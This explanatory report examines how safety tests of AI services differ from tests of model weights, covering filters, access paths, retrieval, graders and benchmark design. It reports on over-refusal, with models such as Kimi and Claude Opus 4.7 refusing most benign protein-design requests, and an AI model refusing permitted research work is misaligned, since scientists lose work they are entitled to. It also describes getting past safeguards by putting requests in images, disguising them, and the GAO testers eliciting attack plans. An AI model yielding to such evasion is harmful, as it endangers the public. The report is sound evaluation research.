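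A text filter can't read a picture, and its developers state which inputs it covers. The failure still matters because a test of the whole service can easily miss it. Zhang and colleagues put the requests in pictures and tested another open model, InternVL3-8B, behind a text filter and behind the multimodal one. The service refused 91 of 100 requests with the text filter and all 100 with the multimodal filter. The text filter had blocked none of the requests and the multimodal filter had blocked 99, but a buyer who saw only the refusals might conclude that the two filters were almost equally good.

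### Separating the filter's blocks from the model's refusals

Zhang and colleagues could tell who had refused because of a simple feature of their setup. When a filter blocked a request, it returned a fixed message and the model never received the request. The filter and the model therefore could not both refuse the same request. Zhang and colleagues counted the exact copies of the fixed message as filter blocks, then used an AI judge to find refusals among the model's own replies. The filter's share of the refusals is

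share = filter blocks / (filter blocks + model refusals)

An evaluator who has saved the replies can calculate this without running the test again. This is harder for an outsider, because a commercial service may not disclose whether a refusal came from its filter or its model.

They applied the formula to the WildGuard filter in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, in three settings. In one, the request was in the image. In the other two, an attacker disguised the request and sent it as text, and these two settings differed in which version of the request the filter received.

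| What WildGuard received | Filter blocks per 100 requests | Model refusals per 100 requests | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral sentence, with the request in an image | 0 | All of the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A real attacker can choose either of the first two settings. The third can't happen in a real service, because if the filter received the original request, the disguise would already have failed. It can happen in a test if the evaluator's software gives the filter the original request instead of the disguised one, and that makes the filter look far better than it is. The rate of harmful answers was 25% to 48% when WildGuard received the disguised request and 1% when it received the original.

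This mistake is easy to make because a benchmark may store the original request next to the disguised one without labels showing which one an attacker would send. Zhang and colleagues also examined the code of four other test programs and found similar risks, but they found no published results inflated by the problem.

Other defences gained less from reading the original request, or nothing. ECSO, one of these, describes an attached image in words, checks the request again and may write a new answer. Its largest apparent benefit, a fall of 63 percentage points in harmful answers, shrank to 3 points when ECSO received what an attacker would actually send. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the original request would mostly help ECSO recognise harm. It mattered mainly when ECSO rewrote the answer, because the model was then responding to a plain request that it could easily refuse. A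 third defence, which rewords a request several times and takes a majority vote on the answers, worked equally well with or without the original request.

The filter's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevented. In one test, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 disguised requests, but harmful answers fell only from 57 to 48. Most of the blocked requests would probably have failed to get a harmful answer anyway. To measure what a filter adds, an evaluator also has to run the same requests without it.

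The exact percentages are unlikely to apply elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues calculated them for one filter, two fairly small open models and two kinds of disguise, with 100 requests in each test. Their figures for harmless requests come from one model. AI judges decided which answers were harmful. Three other judges agreed on the direction of every reported difference, but the absolute rates depended on the judge. The researchers tested filters that check the input, so an output filter might have caught some of the answers that got through. But the central result doesn't depend on these details.

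### How benchmarks and system cards test other modalities

Public tests for these problems have been slow to appear. In 2025 François and colleagues called the lack of multimodal safety benchmarks "a clear gap". Some existing benchmarks are also too easy. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Hu and colleagues, who found that the text in such tests often states what is dangerous in the picture. A model can then refuse without looking at the picture, so its score is weak evidence that it understood the picture.

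In the Hateful Memes Challenge, a 2020 competition to detect hateful combinations of pictures and captions, the winning systems received each caption as typed text as well as the picture. Parcalabescu and colleagues point out that an ideal system would read the caption from the picture, as a person does. A moderation system that relies on typed captions would need a reliable way to extract them from the memes people post.

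Developers also run their own tests and report them in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for harmful requests that combine text and images, in four categories. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 99.9% of requests involving hate, 97.5% of those involving extremism, 98.9% for self-harm and 98.6% for erotic content. The card's written tests cover more categories, including violent crime, other crime and sexual content involving minors.

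On extremism, the failure rate rose from 1.4% for GPT-5.5 to 2.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that such small declines in performance were not statistically significant, but it doesn't give the number of requests. With 200 requests, failures would have risen from about three to five, which could easily be chance, but with 5,000 they would have risen from 70 to 125, which would be hard to dismiss. Without the number, readers can't tell how large a decline the test could detect.

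OpenAI also tried to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave after release. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the last reply, and counted how many replies broke its rules. These conversations are much closer to ordinary use than a set of deliberately difficult requests. But OpenAI left out multimodal conversations, so the forecast doesn't cover those in which people upload photographs.

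Two months later, OpenAI ran the same image test on its next flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that results generally improved, apart from a decline in the hate category that was not significant. Reusing a test makes it easier to compare models, but scores already close to 100% leave little room to show progress.

For voice, OpenAI built two new tests. One used recordings from people who had agreed to share their conversations, chosen because the older voice models had handled them badly. These recordings include long conversations and persistent attempts to wear the model down. The other test used artificial speech, which OpenAI generated from its own safety rules and which can cover dangers that few users have ever mentioned. On the real recordings, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 for handling emotional reliance, down from its predecessor's 0.88, but OpenAI again found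 that the difference was not significant.

Some voice risks have no equivalent in text. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* covered whether the model would identify a speaker by voice or imitate someone without permission. For GPT-Live, testers also tried childlike voices and distorted audio. They tested the models without the system's outer safeguards, which can interrupt an answer, play a spoken warning or end the call, so their findings describe the models' own behaviour more than what a caller would experience.

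The scored voice tests, by contrast, let GPT-Live pass work to other models, as it does in the real product. This makes the tests more realistic, but a score may partly reflect another model's safety training. If OpenAI replaced that model, the score could change even if GPT-Live's weights stayed the same.

The tests of generated pictures examine the whole service. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Images 2.5 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and sorted the results into three groups. These are some of the results for its main model:

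| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Blocked, as a share of all that were not safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The last column, calculated from OpenAI's figures, shows why the categories should be examined separately. The image model rarely produced a safe picture for the sexual prompts, so the service depended almost entirely on its filters, which caught nearly all the unsafe ones. For wrongdoing, most pictures were safe before filtering, but the filters missed a larger share of the unsafe ones, and users would have seen more than five times as many unsafe pictures as with the sexual prompts. The column is only a rough measure of the filters, because they blocked some requests before the model generated anything,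 and some of those pictures might have been harmless.

Some categories were also very small. The service showed no unsafe pictures for extremism, but the reported percentages suggest that this category had only 39 prompts. A service with a true failure rate of 7% would have about a 6% chance of showing no failures in a test that size. Every prompt in the main test was an attempt to get a forbidden picture, so the results don't measure how often the service blocks harmless requests.

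OpenAI also tested whether the image model could provide dangerous knowledge. It gave the model questions from its biology and hacking tests for language models, told it to draw its reasoning and final answer, and graded the answer in the picture. The model stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold in both subjects. OpenAI still applied the biological safeguards it uses for High models, and its monitor checks both the pictures users upload and those the model creates.

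Each of these tests is built around a particular product: typed text with images for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, speech for GPT-Live, and generated pictures for ChatGPT Images. But a person might use speech and an image together, for example by pointing a phone camera at a bottle of pills and asking aloud how many would be dangerous. Good scores on the separate tests would not show whether an assistant that accepts both can connect the question to the label and detect the distress in the person's voice.

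## Testing the service as users reach it

People can use Claude through Anthropic's app or paid API, a cloud company that rents out the model, or a product that another firm has built on it. These access paths can lead to the same weights with different instructions, filters and tools around them. A tester who wants to know what users will experience therefore has to test the path those users take.

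### What differs between access paths

A developer can switch its consumer app to a new version of the model without asking anyone, while customers of the programming interface can often stay on a particular version. The same filter can also have different effects in the app and through the interface. Only Anthropic's apps rerouted Claude Fable 5's flagged requests by default, so a student with a harmless biology question could get an answer in the app but a refusal from a study tool built on the interface.

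A third-party cloud provider may run its own filters, offer fewer tools or take longer to adopt a new version. Someone who runs a local copy makes all these decisions alone. Local copies also vary, because many people compress the weights to fit them on a cheaper computer. Compression changes the weights slightly, so a tester should check whether the compressed model still refuses what the original refused.

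An attacker can try several paths and keep the one that works best. If h(m, p) is the share of harmful requests that succeed against model m through path p, the attacker's success rate is roughly

h_attacker(m) = max h(m, p), taken over every path p open to the attacker

Suppose 0.5% of harmful requests succeed in the app and 4% succeed through a cloud company. A determined attacker will use the cloud company, so making the app safer won't stop them. A school that gives its pupils only the app can mostly ignore the 4%.

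### RefusalBench and the trouble with refusal rates

Biologists now use language models to run chains of protein-design software, and a refusal at any step can stop the whole job. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 models refused this kind of work in May 2026.

The benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same task, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, but name different targets. The benign version uses a human protein. The borderline version uses a protein from a dangerous microbe, such as the one that causes tuberculosis. The dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict US controls, which could matter for both medicine and weapons. Because the task stays the same within a set, differences in refusals should mostly reflect the target.

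Every model received each prompt five times, with the same two-sentence system prompt, and AI judges sorted the replies. A strict refusal was a reply that declined or deflected the task. The strict refusal rate ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

A high rate could mean that a model is careful about dangerous biology or that it refuses biology in general. To tell these apart, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, a statistic that medical researchers use to judge diagnostic tests:

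J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model scores 1 if it refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses all requests or none.

| Model | All requests refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100.0% | 0.667 |
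| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

Kimi and Llama have opposite refusal rates but almost the same J, because neither distinguishes much between a human protein and a toxin. Grok has the highest J of the 19 models, though six others refused more often. Opus 4.7 refused far more benign requests than Opus 4.6 but no more dual-use ones, since Opus 4.6 already refused all of those.

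J is a better summary than the refusal rate, but it assumes that a missed dual-use request and a false refusal are equally bad. Grok answered 18.3% of the dual-use requests, while Opus 4.6 answered none. A company that worries much more about giving dangerous help than about wrongly refusing biologists could reasonably prefer Opus 4.6 despite its lower J.

J also depends on which requests the tester thinks a model should refuse. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so it isn't clear that a model should refuse them. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 further prompts that ask for something explicitly harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused these 96% of the time, and Grok and Opus 4.7 always refused them. If J is calculated with these prompts instead of the dual-use ones, Gemini's score rises from 0.132 to 0.922, close to Grok's 0.970, while Opus 4.7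 stays at 0.234. Gemini may have been doing what many biologists would want by helping with research and refusing requests for harm. Llama refused only one of 75 attempts on the harmful prompts, so it scores poorly with either set of prompts.

Counting only strict refusals also misses partial answers. Half of the 18 leading models (Llama was included only for comparison) often responded to dual-use requests with warnings followed by part of the answer. Whether such a response is safe depends on which part of the answer it includes.

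### Where Claude's refusals came from

The four Claude models refused much more often than most others. After accounting for task type and risk level, their odds of refusing were about 21 times those of other companies' models. This estimate is uncertain because the test included only four Claude models, and the plausible range is about 6 to 78. Weidener and colleagues argue that the estimate describes Anthropic's access path, meaning the weights and filters together, rather than the weights alone.

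Their first piece of evidence is that 99.8% of Claude's 2,223 strict refusals received the same reason code, for citing a safety policy. They consider this more consistent with a filter that returns a few standard messages than with a model that reasons about each case. But a model can also learn to refuse in standard phrases. And the labelling procedure automatically gave this code to replies that a provider's content filter had blocked, which may explain some of the uniformity.

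The second piece of evidence is that the Claude models' refusal rates were stable across system prompts. The researchers tried four other system prompts with five models on 36 of the prompts. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A filter that reads only the user's request would be unaffected by the system prompt. However, Opus 4.7 already refused so many requests that its rate had little room to rise, and thorough refusal training could also keep a model's refusal rate steady.

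A comparison between two versions of Claude is more persuasive. The results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differed on only six of 703 matched attempts. The test settings added some randomness to each reply, so two different sets of weights would probably have differed more often if each had determined its own results. A shared filter easily explains the agreement. There is also direct evidence of filtering on the 15 explicitly harmful prompts, where every Claude refusal came back marked as filtered content. But the marker doesn't show whether the model would have refused if the request hadn't been blocked.

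Claude refused every borderline request to design or analyse a protein, but only 35% of borderline requests to write data-processing scripts. Either a trained filter or the model itself could have learned to treat the two kinds of request differently.

The access-path explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. It also doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 refused 112 attempts that Opus 4.6 had allowed, and allowed only one that Opus 4.6 had refused. Anthropic might have put a stricter filter in front of Opus 4.7, trained it to refuse more, or done both, and the replies would look the same to a customer. RefusalBench used one access path for each model, so it never compared the same weights with and without a filter. SecureBio could make that comparison for GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI supplied the variants.

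If a filter keeps interrupting a biologist's work, Anthropic could exempt approved laboratories without changing the model. If the refusals come from the model's weights, the laboratory would need a different version of the model.

### Ranking hosted services against downloaded weights

Models are harder to compare when some are available only as services and others can be downloaded. On December 1, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that covers both. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the company tests proprietary models through their makers' own endpoints, the addresses where customers' software sends requests, and runs open-weight models on local computers without safety classifiers.

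The index combines four public tests with one that Artificial Analysis developed to check whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. Like J, it considers both harmful requests and harmless ones on similar subjects, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything, but it gives more weight than J does to refusing the harmful ones. The first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as mass-casualty weapons, and leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as bias. This avoids some of the doubt that RefusalBench's dual-use prompts raise about how a model should respond, but the index can't measure how well models handle difficult cases.

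A proprietary model's score reflects its refusal training and any filters its maker runs, while an open model's score reflects only the weights and the basic software needed to run them. Suppose two models each refuse 80% of harmful requests because of their training, and the proprietary one also has a filter that stops three-quarters of the rest. The proprietary model will score 95% and the open model 80%, although their training was equally good. That ranking would be correct for the two products as tested, but it would mislead a bank that planned to run the open model behind a similar filter, because the bank's system might also refuse about 95%.

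Artificial Analysis defends the different treatment by saying that the test simulates how "a motivated actor could engage with each model". This is a good reason to leave out the filters, since an attacker who has downloaded the weights won't install any.

But the same attacker could also fine-tune the model to weaken its refusals, so testing the weights as published probably makes open models look safer against this attacker than they are. A proprietary model could also look too safe if a cloud company offers it with weaker filters than those on its maker's endpoint. The index is most useful for someone choosing between the makers' services and unmodified downloads, but attackers and most businesses have more options than these.

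Artificial Analysis launched the index with a list of risks that it developed with NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies. Several of these companies make AI models, so model makers helped decide which risks the index covers, though that doesn't show that the scores are biased.

### Covert tests of four chatbots

Both of these rankings depend on large sets of prepared prompts. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, instead had people try to get something dangerous out of consumer chatbots. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is dated October and became public on November 18.

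In spring 2026 the investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. They asked two of them for help with a bomb attack meant to kill many people, and two for help with an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they assigned the chatbots to the scenarios at random and used ordinary subscriber accounts. They planned to stop testing a chatbot once it had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

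All four chatbots produced such information in less than 12 hours. Each suggested a method and a location, and three also suggested when to attack. The safeguards responded in every test by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques that GAO did not publish.

The investigators then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. Some details were wrong. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan misplaced roads and that high walls would have blocked the view in another. GAO still judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Nobody built a device or attacked anything, and Brinsa notes that the investigators could not verify every step.

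The testers succeeded in all four tests, so such failures are not very rare. If each test had only a 47% chance of success, all four would have succeeded about 5% of the time. The true chance was therefore probably higher than 47%, at least for these two scenarios and for testers with that much time and skill. The report can't show which chatbot was safest, because each was tested only once, the scenarios differed, and GAO did not reveal which company made which chatbot.

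It also can't show how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could already do. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, and says the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. But investigators didn't plan the same attack with an ordinary search engine in any of the four tests, so the time saved is an estimate. Measuring marginal risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would require that comparison.

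One company's own figures show why counting refusals can be misleading. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the company told the investigators that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third received harmless answers, a third received refusals, and a third led to something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that "those safeguards didn't work", because the investigators still got what they wanted.

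OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. At that rate, someone who exchanged 100 messages would have about a 60% chance of at least one failure, if every message were equally likely to produce one. Answers that are acceptable separately can also add up to a plan for misuse, so testing whole projects makes more sense for this kind of misuse than testing single replies.

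The type of account may have affected the results. The investigators began with free accounts and later paid for higher limits on three of the services. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told them that it has separate moderation policies for registered, paying users in the US. A free user, or a user in another country, might therefore have reached the same weights through different safeguards, so naming the Grok app does not fully describe how a user reached the model.

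All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. According to Mascaro, Google pointed out that the investigators had used earlier models, and Anthropic took the finding seriously but could not verify it. These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that the same attempts would now fail.

### How documents, memory and tools change a model's behaviour

Deployed products often give the model text that the user didn't write. A company chatbot may search the firm's files and add the most relevant ones to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A memory feature adds notes from earlier conversations. Both can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

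RAG can make a model more accurate, but An and colleagues found in 2025 that it often made models less safe, even though 94.7% of the documents in their study were safe. They suspected that harmless text on a subject might lead a model to output dangerous information it had already learned. But the documents varied from question to question, which made the cause hard to identify.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Each model answered with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same subject that did not include it, and with random harmless documents. The benchmark supplied the documents directly, so a model could not look safe just because a search tool had failed to find the page with the answer.

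The share of questions that each model answered correctly shows how much harmful information it provided:

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same subject, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
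| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure accuracy. Three safety classifiers judged harm separately, and a reply counted as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The unsafe rates were lower than the accuracy rates, but they were also highest for every model when the documents included the answer.

A model's safety without documents did not reliably predict its safety with them. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe when the documents included the answer. A hospital that chose Qwen based on ordinary safety scores could find its chatbot much less safe than expected after connecting it to the hospital's files.

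Related documents that lacked the answer affected the models differently. Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe replies about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi's rate rose slightly and Qwen's rose more. This partly supports An and colleagues, but it doesn't suggest that harmless documents weaken every model's refusals.

All five models were safest when given random documents, so a longer prompt alone doesn't seem to cause the problem. Accuracy may have been low in that condition because models tend to look for the answer in the documents they receive, and these documents didn't contain it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish a model that is unwilling to help from one that can't find the information. If a model refuses only because it can't find the information, the refusal gives no protection once somebody adds a page that contains it.

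The experiment probably overstates the practical danger of using Wikipedia, since anyone can read the same page without a chatbot. But a chemical company's private archive could contain procedures that are not public, and its chatbot might explain them to an employee who would never have found or understood them alone. The five models were also fairly small and ran without filters. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because the questions would have broken the terms of service, so the size of the effect in the leading products is unclear.

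Fewer studies have tested memory directly, but research on long prompts suggests some risks. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite work in which models became worse at recognising harmful content in long texts and more willing to answer harmful questions. Other researchers found that a model can drift from its usual assistant character during a long conversation, such as one that resembles therapy. A tester who starts a new conversation for every question would miss both effects.

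Besides changing the text, agent software lets a model search, run programs and use the results to decide what to do next. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite a 2025 study of AI agents with search by Yu and colleagues, which also found that safety got worse and concluded that the decline was "largely independent of retrieved context itself". This is hard to reconcile with RAG-Safety-Bench, where including the answer had a strong effect. The results may differ because the agents searched for themselves, while the five models received documents that somebody else had chosen. Working as an agent might itself weaken refusals, whatever the agent reads. To check this, a tester would have to give the same weights the same documents, once in a plain chat and once inside the agent software.

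Agents can also refuse too much. Weidener and colleagues describe a study in which Cai and colleagues asked six leading models to work as agents with protein-design tools, and three of them refused every task. A refusal rate that seems tolerable in a chatbot can keep an agent from finishing a long job. If a model refuses 3% of benign steps, as Grok did in RefusalBench, it has about a 74% chance of completing ten steps without a refusal. At Opus 4.6's rate of 33.3%, the chance is under 2%. These estimates assume that refusals are independent, but real refusals cluster on certain tasks, so some jobs would never finish even if others ran smoothly.

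### What an outside test can miss

Tests through public access paths measure what users encounter, and outsiders can run them without the developer's permission. But the developer can change the service at any time, such as by adjusting a threshold or a system prompt, without telling anyone.

Running the same prompts every week would reveal large changes in the service but might not reveal small ones. Each benign refusal rate in RefusalBench comes from about 235 replies. If the replies were independent, two runs of an unchanged service with a rate near 33% could differ by about eight percentage points by chance. A rise to 77% would be easy to detect, but a fall to 28% could be mistaken for chance variation. Testers also have to keep some prompts private, because a developer could otherwise tune its filters to the published ones.

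Testers may notice that something happened without knowing why. After GAO finished its tests, one company suspended the covert account, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. Brinsa reports that the investigators could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. The deletions came too late to stop the plans, and they might help against someone who needs several weeks only if they were safeguards.

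Results for hosted services also go out of date quickly. At least five months passed between the spring tests and the public release of the GAO report, and the companies had replaced some of the models by then. Adding new models to a leaderboard doesn't solve this on its own, because the old scores stay in the table while the services behind them change. Results for the open models in Artificial Analysis's index are easier to recheck. The developer can't alter weights that somebody has already downloaded, so another tester can run them with the same settings a year later and check whether the original result was right.

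## What a safety result should say about the thing tested

Another tester can repeat a result only if the first one recorded the weights, settings and filters in use. Developers publish most of this information in system cards or model cards. Readers have to check what each result covers instead of relying on the document's title, because many results in OpenAI's and Anthropic's "system cards" describe a model with its filters off.

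### What developers state

Anthropic sets a sensible general rule in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, and each section names the configuration it evaluated. It uses Mythos to measure underlying ability and Fable to measure what the public will experience.

The configuration tested can change what a result means. A helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 planned a simulated influence campaign well enough to score within the range linked to one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated people. The result is also weak evidence about Fable, which has refusal training. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model, as an agent, refused malicious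 requests less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated. The production safeguards were off, so customers may see a different rate.

Shorter documents often omit these details. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly on the basis of "offline tests", but doesn't specify which safeguards were on. It also says OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Two people using the same weights in the same app could therefore get different refusals, so testers should also record whether the account was flagged.

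One sentence can prevent a misunderstanding. OpenAI published Astra's hacking results, including a perfect score on the ExploitBench test, with a note that they reflected "Daybreak Blue access, not the default production configuration".

### One system card, result by result

The GPT-5.6 system card (July 2026) shows how much this information can vary within one document. The table marks what OpenAI states with each of five results.

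| Result | Checkpoint | Safeguards outside the model | Modalities | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests | Variant name only | Off | Not stated | Not stated |
| Forecast from past ChatGPT conversations | Variant name only | Counts the model's own outputs | Multimodal conversations left out | Not stated |
| Harmful requests with images | Variant name only | Not stated | Text and images | Not stated |
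| Avoiding accidental data loss | Variant name only | No extra cautionary prompt, filters not stated | Not stated | A task environment, without details |
| Asking before risky computer actions | Variant name only | Policy in the system message, filters not stated | Not stated | Computer use, without details |

The variants are named Sol, Terra and Luna. A name is enough to choose a product, but OpenAI updates its models after release, so a tester who wants to repeat a result needs the exact checkpoint.

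The gap in the third row makes two of the results hard to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe answers on extremism 96.2% of the time in the first test and 97.5% in the image test. These similar rates aren't enough to conclude that images cause no extra trouble, because the tests used different requests and it is unclear whether the second had filters.

The choice of requests can affect the result even more than the filters do. Sol produced forbidden sexual content on 5.2% of the difficult requests, about 74 times the 0.07% rate that OpenAI forecast for ordinary ChatGPT replies. Both figures can be right because OpenAI built the difficult test around cases that its existing models handled badly, while the forecast covers what people normally ask.

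A safety result should also include the model's reasoning setting, which controls how much it works through a problem before answering. For an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest settings on offer, because most people use those, and its ability tests at the highest, to find an upper limit. Someone who chooses the highest setting is therefore using a model whose refusals OpenAI has not tested at that setting.

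### The grader is part of the measurement

Another AI model with written instructions usually decides whether each answer is harmful. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how much the choice of judge and instructions matters. They separated each of five popular safety benchmarks into its requests and its scorer, meaning the judge model together with its instructions and scale. They then used every scorer to grade 13 open models' answers to every set of requests. Each model answered each request once, so all five scorers judged the same text.

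These are the results for the requests from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | Share of answers judged unsafe | What the scorer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% | Any level of answer |
| StrongREJECT | About 45% | A specific and convincing answer |
| HarmEval | About 35% | An ethical concern |
| HEx-PHI | About 29% | The degree to which the answer breaks a usage policy |
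| JailbreakBench | About 12% | Specific harmful details |

A developer could report 97% or 12% for the same answers, depending on the scorer, without making a mistake. Across the study, changing the scorer moved the results more than changing the requests (median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). The pattern held for eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat it as suggestive because their sample was small.

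The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank whatever the method. Models in the middle changed rank more, especially those fine-tuned for a profession. One finance model's rank varied across nine places, and that of Meditron3, a medical model, across six. A hospital comparing two medical chatbots is probably choosing among models like these, whose rankings are the least dependable.

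Agreement between the benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. They ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. So a good privacy score on one benchmark is weak evidence that a model would do well on another benchmark's privacy questions.

The choice of grader can reverse a comparison between models. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports that, by human labels, one automated attack succeeded about equally often against two older models, at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. One automatic grader put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama-3 look safer. Another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes it look more dangerous. The first grader missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The second flagged 34 harmless replies, nearly all of them refusals to help with bombs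 or weapons, apparently because it reacted more to the subject than to what the model wrote.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concludes that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on a set of tests someone built. A report should therefore name the requests and the grader next to the score, and a comparison between two models is convincing only if the requests and grader were the same for both.

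### What an attack proves and a score does not

If a person confirms that even one answer is harmful, that answer proves the tested service can cause that harm. A better safeguard score doesn't rule out the harm, because the score covers only the attacks in the test and may count something other than harm.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that most of the seven safeguards it tested did little to prevent harm. Attacks in fluent language succeeded 74% of the time against an undefended model, with a plausible range of 69% to 79%. Only a guard model, which screens requests, made a large difference, cutting the rate to 3%. With five of the other six safeguards, the rate stayed within the undefended model's range.

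The study's AI judge also returned a refusal instead of a grade on 240 of 8,003 responses, usually when the attack had worked and the answer was too harmful for the judge to discuss. Counting those refusals as safe results would have understated the attacks' success rate by seven to nine percentage points for each defence.

An average can also improve while the service becomes easier to attack. Suppose a company replaces a filter that reads text and images with a text-only filter that is better at text. The share of harmful typed requests that succeed falls from 4% to 1%, but the share of harmful image requests that succeed rises from 2% to 8%. If 80% of harmful requests are typed, the overall rate falls from 3.6% to 2.4%. But an attacker who finds and uses the easier route now succeeds 8% of the time, up from 4%. The company therefore needs to report the rate for each route as well as the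 average.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Providers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk and expressly does not cover AI systems. But it asks these providers to consider the system architecture their model is reasonably likely to be used in, the other software around it and the computing power available when it runs. The chapter's stated reason is that these affect what the model does, including how well its safeguards work.

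The Code's examples of safeguards include both training measures, such as clean training data and refusal training, and controls around the model, such as filters and staged access. A good report under the Code therefore has to describe more than the weights.

How far "reasonably foreseeable" extends is debatable. The provider of a popular model can foresee that customers will connect it to document search, because thousands already do, but not what one chemical company's archive contains. It would be fair for the provider to test the model with typical documents and state which kinds it used, and for the chemical company to test the model with its own documents.

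### A record of the unit

Most of the missing information would fit on half a page. The example below is for WardHelp, an invented assistant that nurses use to ask about medicines. It runs on an invented model called Northlight 3.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | Northlight 3, checkpoint of August 12, 2026, uncompressed |
| Further training | Adapter version 4, trained on 8,000 discharge letters |
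| System prompt | Hospital prompt, version 11 |
| Filters | Input filter version 2.3 on, reads text only. No output filter |
| Modalities | Product accepts text and photographs and answers in text. Test used text only |
| Tools | Drug guide search on. No web search or memory |
| Access path | Staff app, ordinary nurse account |
| Elicitation effort | Default reasoning setting, one attempt per request, no rewording after a refusal |
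| Date | November 2 to 4, 2026 |
| Requests and grading | 600 harmful and 300 harmless requests written by pharmacists. AI judge, with pharmacists checking a sample |
| Result | No harmful answers. Nine false refusals (3%) |

The hospital could accurately claim that in early November its staff app gave no harmful answers to 600 typed requests, each tried once. "WardHelp is safe" would be a much broader claim. Even for requests like these, a service that fails once in 200 requests on average would have about a 5% chance of answering all 600 without a failure. The test also provides little evidence about whether a nurse could get a harmful answer by repeatedly rewording a question.

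Unlike the score, the entries for filters and modalities show that the app accepts photographs but its only filter can't read them. The hospital can see from these entries, without running an attack, that it should test photographs next.

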